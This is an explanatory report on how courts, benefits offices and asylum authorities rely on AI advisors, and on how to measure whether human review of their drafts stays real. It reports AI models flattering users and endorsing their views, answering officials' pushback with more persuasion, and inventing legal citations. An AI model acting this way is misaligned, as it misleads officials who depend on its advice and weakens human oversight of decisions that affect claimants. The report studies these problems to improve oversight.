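# How Institutions Hand Over Judgment to AI Advisors, and How to Keep Human Review Real

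## Discretion, advice and what it means to hand over judgment

Courts, welfare offices, tax authorities and licensing bodies decide millions of individual cases a year, and for many of them the law makes a particular official responsible. Officials increasingly use decision support, which is software that informs, drafts or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Some of this software is decades old and applies fixed rules. The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in answer to text, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Where a case calls for judgment, agencies usually keep a person in charge of the outcome, but that person may no longer do the judging, and it is harder to establish whether they do.

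Unemployment appeals in Nevada show how an official can keep the authority to decide while an AI tool drafts the decision. Someone who disputes a decision on benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that the state's employment department was about to add a Google-run AI tool to this process (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). The tool checks the documents and testimony against Nevada law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, work that takes a referee between ten minutes and several hours. The referee then reviews the draft, which an agency spokesperson expected to take 10 to 30 minutes, and signs it.

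The department's award entry for the tool, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), states that referees "retain complete decision-making authority". This is formally correct, since no ruling takes effect without a referee's signature. But under the new process, the referee receives a draft that already sets out which facts matter, which provisions apply and what outcome follows. One referee might check the draft against her hearing notes, look up the statute and rewrite the conclusion. Another might read it only for typing errors, and the signature in the file would not show the difference. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the general problem that an operator can remain responsible for a decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgment itself.

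Nevada's referees have an advantage over many officials because they sit through the hearing and may form a view of the case before any draft arrives. A benefits officer who works only from a file, and reads a software summary of it first, has much less to check the draft against.

### Why officials have discretion, and what it costs

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes by weighing the facts of a case. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, describes how different disciplines understand it. Lawyers tend to see it as a space between legal rules, which the law may grant or officials may take for themselves, while sociologists pay more attention to the official's capacity to judge a situation.

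The standard account of why institutions tolerate so much discretion comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) examines teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that their choices, added together, are the policy that citizens actually receive. Some of their situations are too complicated for a fixed procedure, and others call for a response to the particular person. For example, the public wants sentencing to be impartial but also to fit the circumstances of the offence. Discretion also sustains the workers' self-regard and persuades clients that someone with power over their case is listening.

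Writing more rules does not reliably remove discretion. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so extensive and so often revised that workers could only enforce them selectively. His best example comes from US Veterans Administration hospitals, which for years could not treat veterans as outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors exercised their own judgment by using that exception freely, and few of the patients they listed as awaiting admission ever entered the hospital. When the administration permitted ordinary outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months.

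Lipsky recognised that heavy caseloads push workers into shortcuts, and at worst into favouritism and stereotyping. Prison guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", an offence that could consist of a dirty look. In the mid-twentieth century, Dutch officials gave women smaller student grants than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. One department head refused a grant after seeing the student arrive by car. Individual judgment is also slow. Nevada built up a large backlog of appeals during the pandemic, and its department cites delay and short staffing as reasons for wanting the AI tool.

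So the fair comparison for an official who signs AI drafts is how the same official decided before, which may have been largely by habit and rules of thumb. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes this point about AI advice generally, since such advice can improve poor decisions as well as displace good ones.

### From the counter to the system

The best-known account of how computers changed officials' discretion is also about the Dutch grant office. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the office over four decades. In the mid-1960s it installed computers to store student records and print the officers' decisions. Printing from templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required standard information about each student. Each time the office automated a step, it had to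 formalise the one before. By the early 1980s officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button".

Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the screen-level bureaucracy. Officials still handle individual cases, but only through a form on a screen. In a system-level bureaucracy, they no longer handle routine cases at all. Dutch speeding fines had come close to this by 2002. Police staff entered the roadside cameras' data into a computer, the collection agency's system then issued the fines automatically, and an official considered a case only if the driver appealed. By 2014, computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and settled some 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, *Automated Discretion*, 2020).

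This history supports automation more than it may seem to, since a program that calculates grants can't treat applicants differently because they came by car. Much of the discretion also moved to the people who write the software and decide how to turn a vague legal term into code, while some stayed with officials, where it was harder to see. Zouridis and colleagues note that officials in complex areas of law can still steer an outcome through the way they enter a case into the system, and one study they review found inspectors acting strategically to protect their discretion.

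Practice at the grant office changed over some twenty years, and the new Student Finance Act of 1986 confirmed a change that had already happened. This is weak evidence that judgment slipped away without a decision to give it up. Bovens and Zouridis reconstructed the story afterwards and had no measure of how carefully officers checked the computer's proposals. The officers' discretion also shrank largely because the rules became more detailed, which can happen however attentive the officers are.

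### Coded rules, risk scores and language models

Nearly all the software in that story consisted of coded rules. Programmers write out the conditions for a grant or a fine and the program applies them, which leaves the official with fewer choices. An expert can at least read these rules, but they can still produce unfair results. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six continuous months of unemployment, and so denies it to women on maternity leave.

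A risk score gives an official advice on one question, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and leaves the choice to the official. Riley (2024) describes in *Overriding (In)justice* how a pretrial officer in Virginia assigns points for a defendant's attributes. The total determines a risk level, and a table then gives a recommendation to release or detain based on that level and the type of charge. The judge makes the decision, and the limits of this narrow advice are clear to everyone involved.

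An LLM can give advice in prose on almost any question an official can put into words. It can summarise the testimony, select the statute, assess whether a witness was believable and draft the explanation of the result. Coded rules suited routine cases, where the law has an if-then structure, and people decided the awkward ones. Officials can use LLMs in those awkward cases too, which Lipsky thought no programmed format could handle. But *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, found that LLMs on their own do not reproduce the back-and-forth by which caseworkers reach a decision.

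LLM advisors also leave the official's legal discretion untouched. A Nevada referee may reject any draft for any lawful reason. Bovens and Zouridis could observe discretion shrinking in statutes and organisation charts, but an LLM influences officials through what they read and believe, which would leave no trace in either. This is a reason to be careful about applying findings from one kind of tool to another. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a system that merely "suggests" may output a single number or several paragraphs, and found that many studies of AI in government draw broader conclusions than the system they examined can support.

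### Deference, agreement and error

Deference means adopting the tool's answer because the tool gave it. An override is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Some researchers use "override" more broadly. Riley includes informal adjustments that pretrial officers make to the inputs, such as reading "employed" generously so that a defendant scores as lower risk. These adjustments are not included in counts of rejected recommendations, so official override figures can understate how much judgment officials exercise.

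Officials' agreement with the tool can overstate how much they defer to it. Suppose Nevada's tool meets its contract, which requires that nine in ten of its rulings be correct. A referee who ignored every draft, decided each appeal alone and never erred would still agree with the tool 90% of the time. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases where the person and the AI would recommend different things. Finding those cases requires knowing what the official would have decided without the advice, which an ordinary case file seldom records. A related weakness of the Nevada contract is that it counts a ruling as correct when state workers deem it correct, so if those workers defer to the tool, its measured accuracy goes up.

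An official can also defer in part. A referee who reverses the outcome an AI tool drafted may still have accepted the tool's summary of the evidence without checking any of it.

Officials can rely on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, including evidence in a file that the official never opened. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Psychologists established automation bias mainly in aviation and medicine, and it is less certain how far it extends to public offices. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They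 were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence that people do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts, but it does not settle whether they follow bad advice too readily from either source. A one-time survey also cannot show how officials' reliance on a tool changes over many cases.

Deferring to the tool is sometimes the right policy. If a referee working alone would decide eight appeals in ten correctly and the tool gets nine in ten right, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading her by outcome, under which she over-relies whenever she accepts a draft that turns out to be wrong, from grading her by strategy, under which she behaves properly as long as the tool can be expected to do better than she would. The second standard seems fairer, since she cannot know in advance which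 drafts are wrong. But it requires her to know how accurate the tool is on the kind of case in front of her, and a 90% average is little help. During testing, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong law and sometimes missed documents, and these errors may well be more common in unusual appeals. An official who can tell good advice from bad will make fewer mistakes than the tool or she would alone, which is the main practical argument for having a reviewer.

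All of these terms depend on a case having a right answer. Citing the wrong statute or overlooking a document is an error on anyone's view. But where the law permits several outcomes, there may be no error to catch. An official who always takes the drafted option can then hand over her discretion without making a mistake, and error rates won't measure that loss.

### The hypothesis of gradual erosion

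"You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," Nevada state senator Skip Daly said of the appeals tool. His remark is a fair summary of the gradual-erosion hypothesis, which holds that once officials start to receive AI advice, their review of it gradually weakens without anyone deciding that it should. In a planned withdrawal, someone decides to reduce human review and can be held accountable for that decision, whether it is wise or foolish. For example, an energy-industry practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

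A falling error-catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer corrects, would confirm the hypothesis if the same reviewers were facing errors of similar difficulty. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that a reviewer overrides, is much easier to collect but can mislead. Suppose a referee reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong, and corrects 60 of the wrong ones without changing any correct ones. Her override rate is 6% and her error-catch rate is 60%. A year later, she again reviews 1,000 drafts but corrects only 30 wrong ones, so her override rate has dropped to 3%. Her error-catch rate is still 60% if the developer has halved the number of wrong drafts to 50, but it has fallen to 30% if 100 are still wrong. Shorter review times are also ambiguous, because people get faster at work they understand.

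A steady or rising error-catch rate would count against the hypothesis. So would officials consulting the tool less as they learn its faults, and there are signs of this. Riley cites studies of pretrial risk scores in which any reduction in jailing faded, sometimes within months of the scores' introduction, which is hard to reconcile with judges deferring to the scores more and more. If reviewers caught fewer errors after their hours were cut, that would suggest the cause was a management decision, whether or not managers meant to weaken review.

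Review might also be perfunctory from the first week. That would be a serious failure too, but the remedy would be to change how the agency set up the job. To distinguish this from erosion, an agency has to measure how well reviewers catch errors at launch, before habits form. Nevada could do this with little extra work, because the department has been running its tool on old appeals and could use the faulty drafts from those tests to check what its referees notice.

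## Where written AI advice shapes a decision and why it is hard to check

Before an agency can test its reviewers, it needs to know which parts of the decision its AI tool affects. A Nevada referee who weighs only the testimony in the tool's draft has handed over part of her judgment before she reaches a conclusion, so "the AI drafts and the official decides" is too coarse a description.

### Mapping the entry points

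Written advice can enter a case at six steps. An evaluator can map them by following one real file from arrival to signature and marking each point where the tool's output reaches the official. For each point, the evaluator records what the official would have had to work out herself without the tool, and what she would need to look at to discover that the output was wrong. The evaluator then checks system logs or sits beside her to find out whether she normally looks at it.

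| Step | What the tool supplies | Judgment that moves to the tool | What would reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case selection | A ranking, flag or route | Which cases get a person's attention, and how soon | A random sample of the cases it ranked low |
| Summary of the file | A short account of the evidence | Which facts the official ever sees | The original documents |
| Answers to questions | A reply about the law or the file | Which sources count and what they mean | The statute or page itself, found without the tool |
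| Draft reasoning | Paragraphs that apply the rule to the facts | Which facts matter and why | The official's own outline, written before she reads the draft |
| Recommendation | A proposed outcome | How to weigh the facts against each other | A decision on the same file by someone who has not seen the proposal |
| Signature | A document ready to sign | How much checking is enough | A record of what the official opened and changed |

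Mistakes at the early steps, such as summarising, are harder to catch. An official who knows the file can reject a bad recommendation. But if she knows the file only through a summary that leaves out a fact, she may reach the same wrong conclusion without any recommendation. So a rule that lets AI summarise but not recommend is less cautious than it sounds. A legal opinion on two British asylum tools raises this concern. According to EIN, an immigration law site, the opinion stresses that the tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than simply indexing existing sources.

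One output can also cover several steps, as Nevada's draft ruling does, and an official can't easily read one part without taking in the others.

### One safeguarding referral, step by step

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of almost 110,000 people it has barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published an official transparency record, quoted in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), for a tool that summarises incoming referrals. The tool pulls key points from the evidence, adds a citation to each, and attaches the summary as a PDF when a caseworker first opens the case.

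In a hypothetical case, a care home dismisses a night worker over bruises on a resident and refers him to the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS). In its guidance, the DBS tells employers to have statements, reports and meeting minutes ready, and this employer uploads 90 pages. On page 71, in the minutes of a staff meeting, a colleague mentions an earlier complaint about him.

The software doesn't choose the cases, because the employer refers them and the tool runs on every referral that arrives through the online portal. But it does select what goes into the summary, using one AI model to search the documents, one to caption the images and one to write the text. If the search misses page 71, the summary will describe the incident as the first. The caseworker could then click every citation, find each one correct and still not learn about the missed page.

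The tool makes no recommendation, and according to the record, triage staff still review the evidence and make all decisions. Under the DBS guide to its decision process, they first judge whether there is evidence of relevant conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has worked or might work in a regulated role. A page of key points largely answers these questions. The caseworker would look for an earlier complaint only if something made her suspect there was one.

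At the end of triage she either sends the case on or closes it. If she wrongly sends it on, the mistake can still be caught later, because anyone the service proposes to bar gets a letter with the information against them and eight weeks to respond. No such letter goes out when she wrongly closes a case. Illingworth considers this the more worrying mistake, since a summary with a page missing gives nobody a reason to look further.

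Triage staff have time to read the whole file. About 16 of them share some 1,200 cases a month, or three to four a day each, which leaves roughly two hours a case. The service names over-reliance as a risk, and its remedies include training, mandatory review of the source material and quality checks. It also automatically checks whether the summary follows from the passages the search retrieved, but this can't detect passages the search missed. Before launch, the service tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real ones, but it has not published an accuracy figure. The most useful figure would be how often a summary omits a fact that would have changed the triage decision.

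### Judges and their chambers

The best evidence on use in American courts comes from a random-sample survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Thirty per cent used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

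On the map, most of this use is therefore answers to questions, and the judgment at stake is which authorities a judge reads. Only 4.5% said they used AI to "inform decisions", but legal research also informs decisions, so some judges may have counted only uses that felt like advice on the outcome.

The true figures could be higher or lower. More than three-quarters of the sample did not reply, and interest in AI may have affected who did. Fifteen judges who reported using a tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges also answered for their staff, and reported more use of AI for legal research by others in chambers (39.8%) than by themselves. Several said they did not know what their clerks used, and about a quarter had no official policy. One clerk, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the question from her own memo, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

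Two orders that federal judges withdrew in July 2025 show how a draft can pass through chambers unchecked. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The original order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. Senator Chuck Grassley published the judges' explanations that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against chambers policy, and a clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges wrote that the document had gone onto the docket before the usual review.

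Neither judge had used the tool himself, so a survey asking judges about their own drafting would have missed both cases. We can't tell from two incidents how often this happens. But these errors came to light because the orders were public and the losing side had a lawyer with good reason to check them. Internal summaries, such as the ones at the DBS, don't get checked by an opposing lawyer.

### Benefits and asylum claims

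The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 367 uses of AI in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress by the federal audit office's chief scientist. The best-known use in disability claims is Automated Decision Support, which uses machine learning to help gather evidence. In Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), a senior official explains that the tool checks, for example, whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, and staff then see on screen that "this piece has been satisfied".

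A VA official told a hearing that the tool makes no decisions and that a trained employee decides every claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. That describes the final sign-off, but a screen that marks a legal condition as satisfied has already done more than retrieve documents, and an employee who accepts the mark is accepting the tool's finding. The VA also expects generative AI, the kind that writes text, to become capable of "preliminary adjudication", which would extend AI's role to recommending decisions.

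The published figures make it hard to tell how well the human check works. Average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 by April 2026. The VA put its accuracy at over 94%, counting each issue in a claim separately. Accuracy was 83.31% when a claim with any wrong issue was counted as wrong. Neither accuracy figure separates the tool's mistakes from employees' mistakes or counts the mistakes that employees caught. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), staff said the tool makes errors that can delay or deny benefits. Representative Nikki Budzinski told the hearing that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which would leave fewer people to find the errors.

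An older VA system for survivors' benefits went further and made decisions by predefined rules (WHQR, 2026). The department's inspector general reviewed a year of its output and found that at least 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and had other faults, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence (VA OIG). Payment errors were much rarer. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), found them in at least 2% of some 8,100 grants, at a cost of at least $2.7 million. This system was not an LLM, so its error rate does not carry over to newer tools. But the gap between the two counts matters for anyone auditing written decisions, because checking outcomes alone would have missed most of the faults. Favourable findings generally bind VA staff in later claims, so leaving one out can hurt a family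 that was paid correctly the first time.

The most detailed test of an LLM in benefits work comes from Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) test a tool they built for unemployment adjudicators, who often have to question a worker and an employer before deciding a claim. The tool suggests topics to pursue, the adjudicator picks some or adds her own, and the tool then drafts the questions. It offers no view on eligibility, but it influences the case very early by shaping which facts reach the file. For example, the file won't show that a workplace was unsafe if nobody asks about it.

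Eight adjudicators worked through past claims in which the worker had quit, using the tool only in some weeks. They produced 788 sets of questions, and quality reviewers compared sets for the same claim without knowing how each was produced. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the assisted versions. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited sets to the tool's original drafts.

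Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of automation bias. That is fair for this trial, but the conditions favoured careful work. The agency chose the adjudicators, who had no backlog to clear and knew they were being studied. The researchers also planted no errors, and heavy editing does not prove that an adjudicator would notice a missing topic. The modest results may partly reflect the small model, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which was far weaker than the models of late 2026. There were also signs of a real benefit. Two adjudicators said the tool often pointed them to new topics, and its help closed the gap in quality between them and their colleagues.

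A pilot's results can depend on checks that later disappear. The UK Home Office tested an LLM that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, and a sample of their decisions was of similar quality. But technical specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding on quality applies only to screened summaries.

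In April 2026, all asylum caseworkers got the AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group based on ministers' answers and information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (about 22%) failed. The marking form is not public, so it is unclear how serious those failures were. Claimants can correct their interview record, but they never see the summary.

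### What prose adds to a score

Written AI advice is harder to set aside than a risk score. A judge who distrusts a score can ignore it and read the case file, but written advice overlaps with the file because it restates the evidence, cites the sources and supplies sentences that the official can reuse. Experiments have tested several of these effects separately. Most of the studies of professionals involve doctors, and most of the other studies recruited members of the public, so the results may not fully apply to caseworkers and judges.

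The length and style of an AI's answer affect how much people trust it, even when they are unrelated to its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed lay participants answers from LLMs with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more likely to be right. Explanations worded to reflect the model's own uncertainty narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. Part of the problem is therefore how developers make their tools write, and an agency can set requirements for this when it buys a tool.

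*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested how much 308 lay participants relied on a language model's answers. Adding an explanation increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. When an explanation contradicted itself, participants relied less on incorrect answers. This suggests that people read the explanations, and that a smooth, consistent explanation for an incorrect answer removes a warning sign they would have used.

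Citations can help or mislead, depending on whether readers check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with no citations, relevant citations or random ones. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but trust fell among participants who checked them. Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources. Both studies tested lay users. Their results are compatible if citations help mainly by prompting people to check them, which would help a caseworker with two hours for a file more than one with ten minutes.

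In law, a citation can also be real and still fail to support the claim attached to it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools have changed since, so the rates are out of date, but a clerk who confirms only that a case exists will still miss a citation that doesn't support its claim.

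The best evidence that AI drafts steer professionals comes from doctors answering patients' messages. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 practising physicians replied to messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. The study is small, but officials do a similar task when they read a record and a draft, correct the draft and send it.

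Edited drafts can still reflect the tool's judgment. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Using a Large Language Model to Respond to Patient Messages*, asked six cancer doctors to answer simulated questions, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors wrote on their own. With six doctors this is only suggestive, and some of the added content may have been an improvement. Still, it means the amount of editing, which an agency can easily log, is a poor measure of independence. Colorado's adjudicators edited most of their drafts and still asked more questions per claim with the tool than without it, 4.3 compared with 3.8.

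Written advice can also mislead doctors about the main conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw sound advice. All 44 had completed training in how to use AI critically. The comparison shows the harm from bad advice, but not whether doctors given a typical mix of good and bad advice would do worse than doctors given none.

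### Omissions

A missing fact is harder to catch than a false statement because it leaves the reader nothing to doubt, and people are poor at noticing gaps in an account that looks complete. In a classic experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with whole branches removed for some of them. Those who saw the shortened diagram should have assigned much more of the probability to "all other problems", but they assigned only slightly more. Experienced mechanics did little better, even though they could have listed the missing causes themselves.

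Omissions have already affected benefits decisions. In December 2021 the VA introduced a system that collected veterans' blood pressure readings into a summary, which staff reviewed before deciding claims. Fox News reported the inspector general's finding that incomplete data led to several incorrect decisions. The missing readings were in the treatment records, and staff had the authority to look for them.

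AI summaries can also omit different details depending on the person they describe. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, took the care records of 617 people from an English council, changed only the person's gender, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health needs more often and in stronger terms, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker reading one summary of a woman's file could not have detected this, because each summary was plausible and might contain no false statements. Finding the pattern took thousands of paired summaries. Such comparisons are the agency's job before it buys a tool, because even a careful individual reviewer cannot replace them.

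### When the official can talk to the tool

Unlike a fixed draft, a chatbot can reply to the official's doubts. This helps when she wants to know where a figure came from or see the best case for the opposite outcome, but her attempts to check the advice can also produce more persuasion. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When they checked its facts or pushed back, it often responded with an apology, followed by more data and arguments for its recommendation. The consultants were professionals doing a realistic task, but they used a 2023 model and had no legal duty to decide for themselves.

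Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and a chatbot to consult if they chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even after errors. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance, but people still did better when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

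These participants were lay people with little at stake, and solving a puzzle is unlike deciding a benefits claim. Their behaviour was partly sensible, since they could not have known that someone had tampered with the chatbot. The rise in confidence is the more troubling result for public offices, because they rely on officials to ask for a second opinion when unsure.

A chatbot may also agree too readily. An official who types "this claimant seems evasive, what do you think?" has revealed her first view, and the reply may strengthen it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments with 1,604 lay participants, flattering replies about a personal conflict left people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants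 also rated those replies higher in quality. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test with officials and live case files. Among officials, the effect would be easy to miss because a decision that matches the official's first impression looks like independent judgment.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases, such as people sending messages Claude had written for them in a personal dispute and later regretting it, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These were most common on personal subjects such as relationships, and the data came from consumer accounts, so the rate for office work could be quite different. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so an agency that judges its tool by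 asking staff whether they like it could be badly misled. In Colorado, all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, although it saved them no measurable time and did not improve their questions on average.

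## Measuring whether human review is real

The override rate seems more objective than staff opinions of a tool, and it is easy to calculate because the case system already stores both the recommendation and the final decision. But a manager cannot safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or independence from a high one.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices each use the same tool on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is wrong in 50 of them. Each office overrides 40 recommendations.

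| | Tool alone | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Right recommendations replaced | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 (3.2%) | 4 of 950 (0.4%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 50 | 70 | 18 |

Office A misses 40 of the tool's errors and adds 30 of its own. Its claimants would have had 20 fewer wrong decisions if the staff had signed everything without reading it. Office B misses 14 of the tool's errors and adds 4.

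Office A's staff do have some ability to spot errors. If they had picked 40 cases to override at random, they would have corrected about two errors and introduced 38, leaving 86 errors. But errors are rare, with 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so a reviewer who catches 20% of them reduces the total number of errors only if she overrides fewer than about 1% of the right recommendations. If the tool improves to 99% accuracy, that limit drops to about 0.2%. A better tool therefore makes it harder for a reviewer of unchanged skill to improve the results.

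An agency should always report the error-catch rate with the number of introduced errors, which are cases where the reviewer replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a faint signal from noise. A reviewer can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious, but she will also reject more good advice. To reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, she needs better evidence or more skill.

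Simple totals also give every mistake the same weight. Office A's record might be defensible if its ten corrections restored benefits to families and the 30 errors the office introduced were small overpayments, so the agency should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately.

### Measures of reliance

The error-catch rate does not show whether the tool changed the official's mind, so measures of deference also need her initial judgment.

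The switch fraction measures how often people adopt a tool's advice after first disagreeing with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it by dividing switches to the tool's answer by initial disagreements. Suppose a referee decides 200 appeals before seeing the tool's drafts, disagrees with the draft in 40 and then adopts its outcome in 30 of those. Her switch fraction is 75%. Her agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the tool's, is 95%, but that includes the 160 cases where they agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the switch fraction more loosely, as a percentage of decisions, so anyone comparing two studies should check the denominator.

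Weight of advice does the same job for numbers, such as the size of an overpayment:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

An official who first estimates $1,000, sees the tool's figure of $2,000 and settles on $1,600 has a weight of advice of 0.6. A value of 0 means she ignored the tool and 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the tool's figure.

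*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these two measures describe how much people rely on AI, and that judging whether they should have is harder. That judgment also requires knowing the right answer, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports separate rates for correct and incorrect advice. Relative self-reliance is how often officials keep their initial answer when it is right and the tool's is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the tool's answer when it is right and their initial answer is wrong.

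Relative self-reliance can help an agency choose a remedy. Suppose a referee reviews 50 wrong drafts and catches 15, an error-catch rate of 30%. If she would have decided 30 of the 50 cases correctly on her own, then in 15 of the 35 she missed, she gave up a right answer to follow the draft. She would have decided the other 20 wrongly even without it. Legal training might help with those 20, but it is unlikely to fix the 15 in which she deferred.

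| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ all recommendations | Recommendation, final decision |
| Error-catch rate | Wrong recommendations corrected ÷ all wrong recommendations | Recommendation, final decision, right answer |
| Introduced-error rate | Right recommendations replaced by wrong decisions ÷ all right recommendations | Recommendation, final decision, right answer |
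| Switch fraction | Switches to the tool's answer ÷ initial disagreements | Initial judgment, recommendation, final decision |
| Weight of advice | (Final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) | The same three items, as numbers |
| Relative self-reliance | Right initial answers kept ÷ cases where the official began right and the tool was wrong | Initial judgment, recommendation, final decision, right answer |
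| Relative AI reliance | Corrections accepted ÷ cases where the official began wrong and the tool was right | Initial judgment, recommendation, final decision, right answer |

### Getting the data

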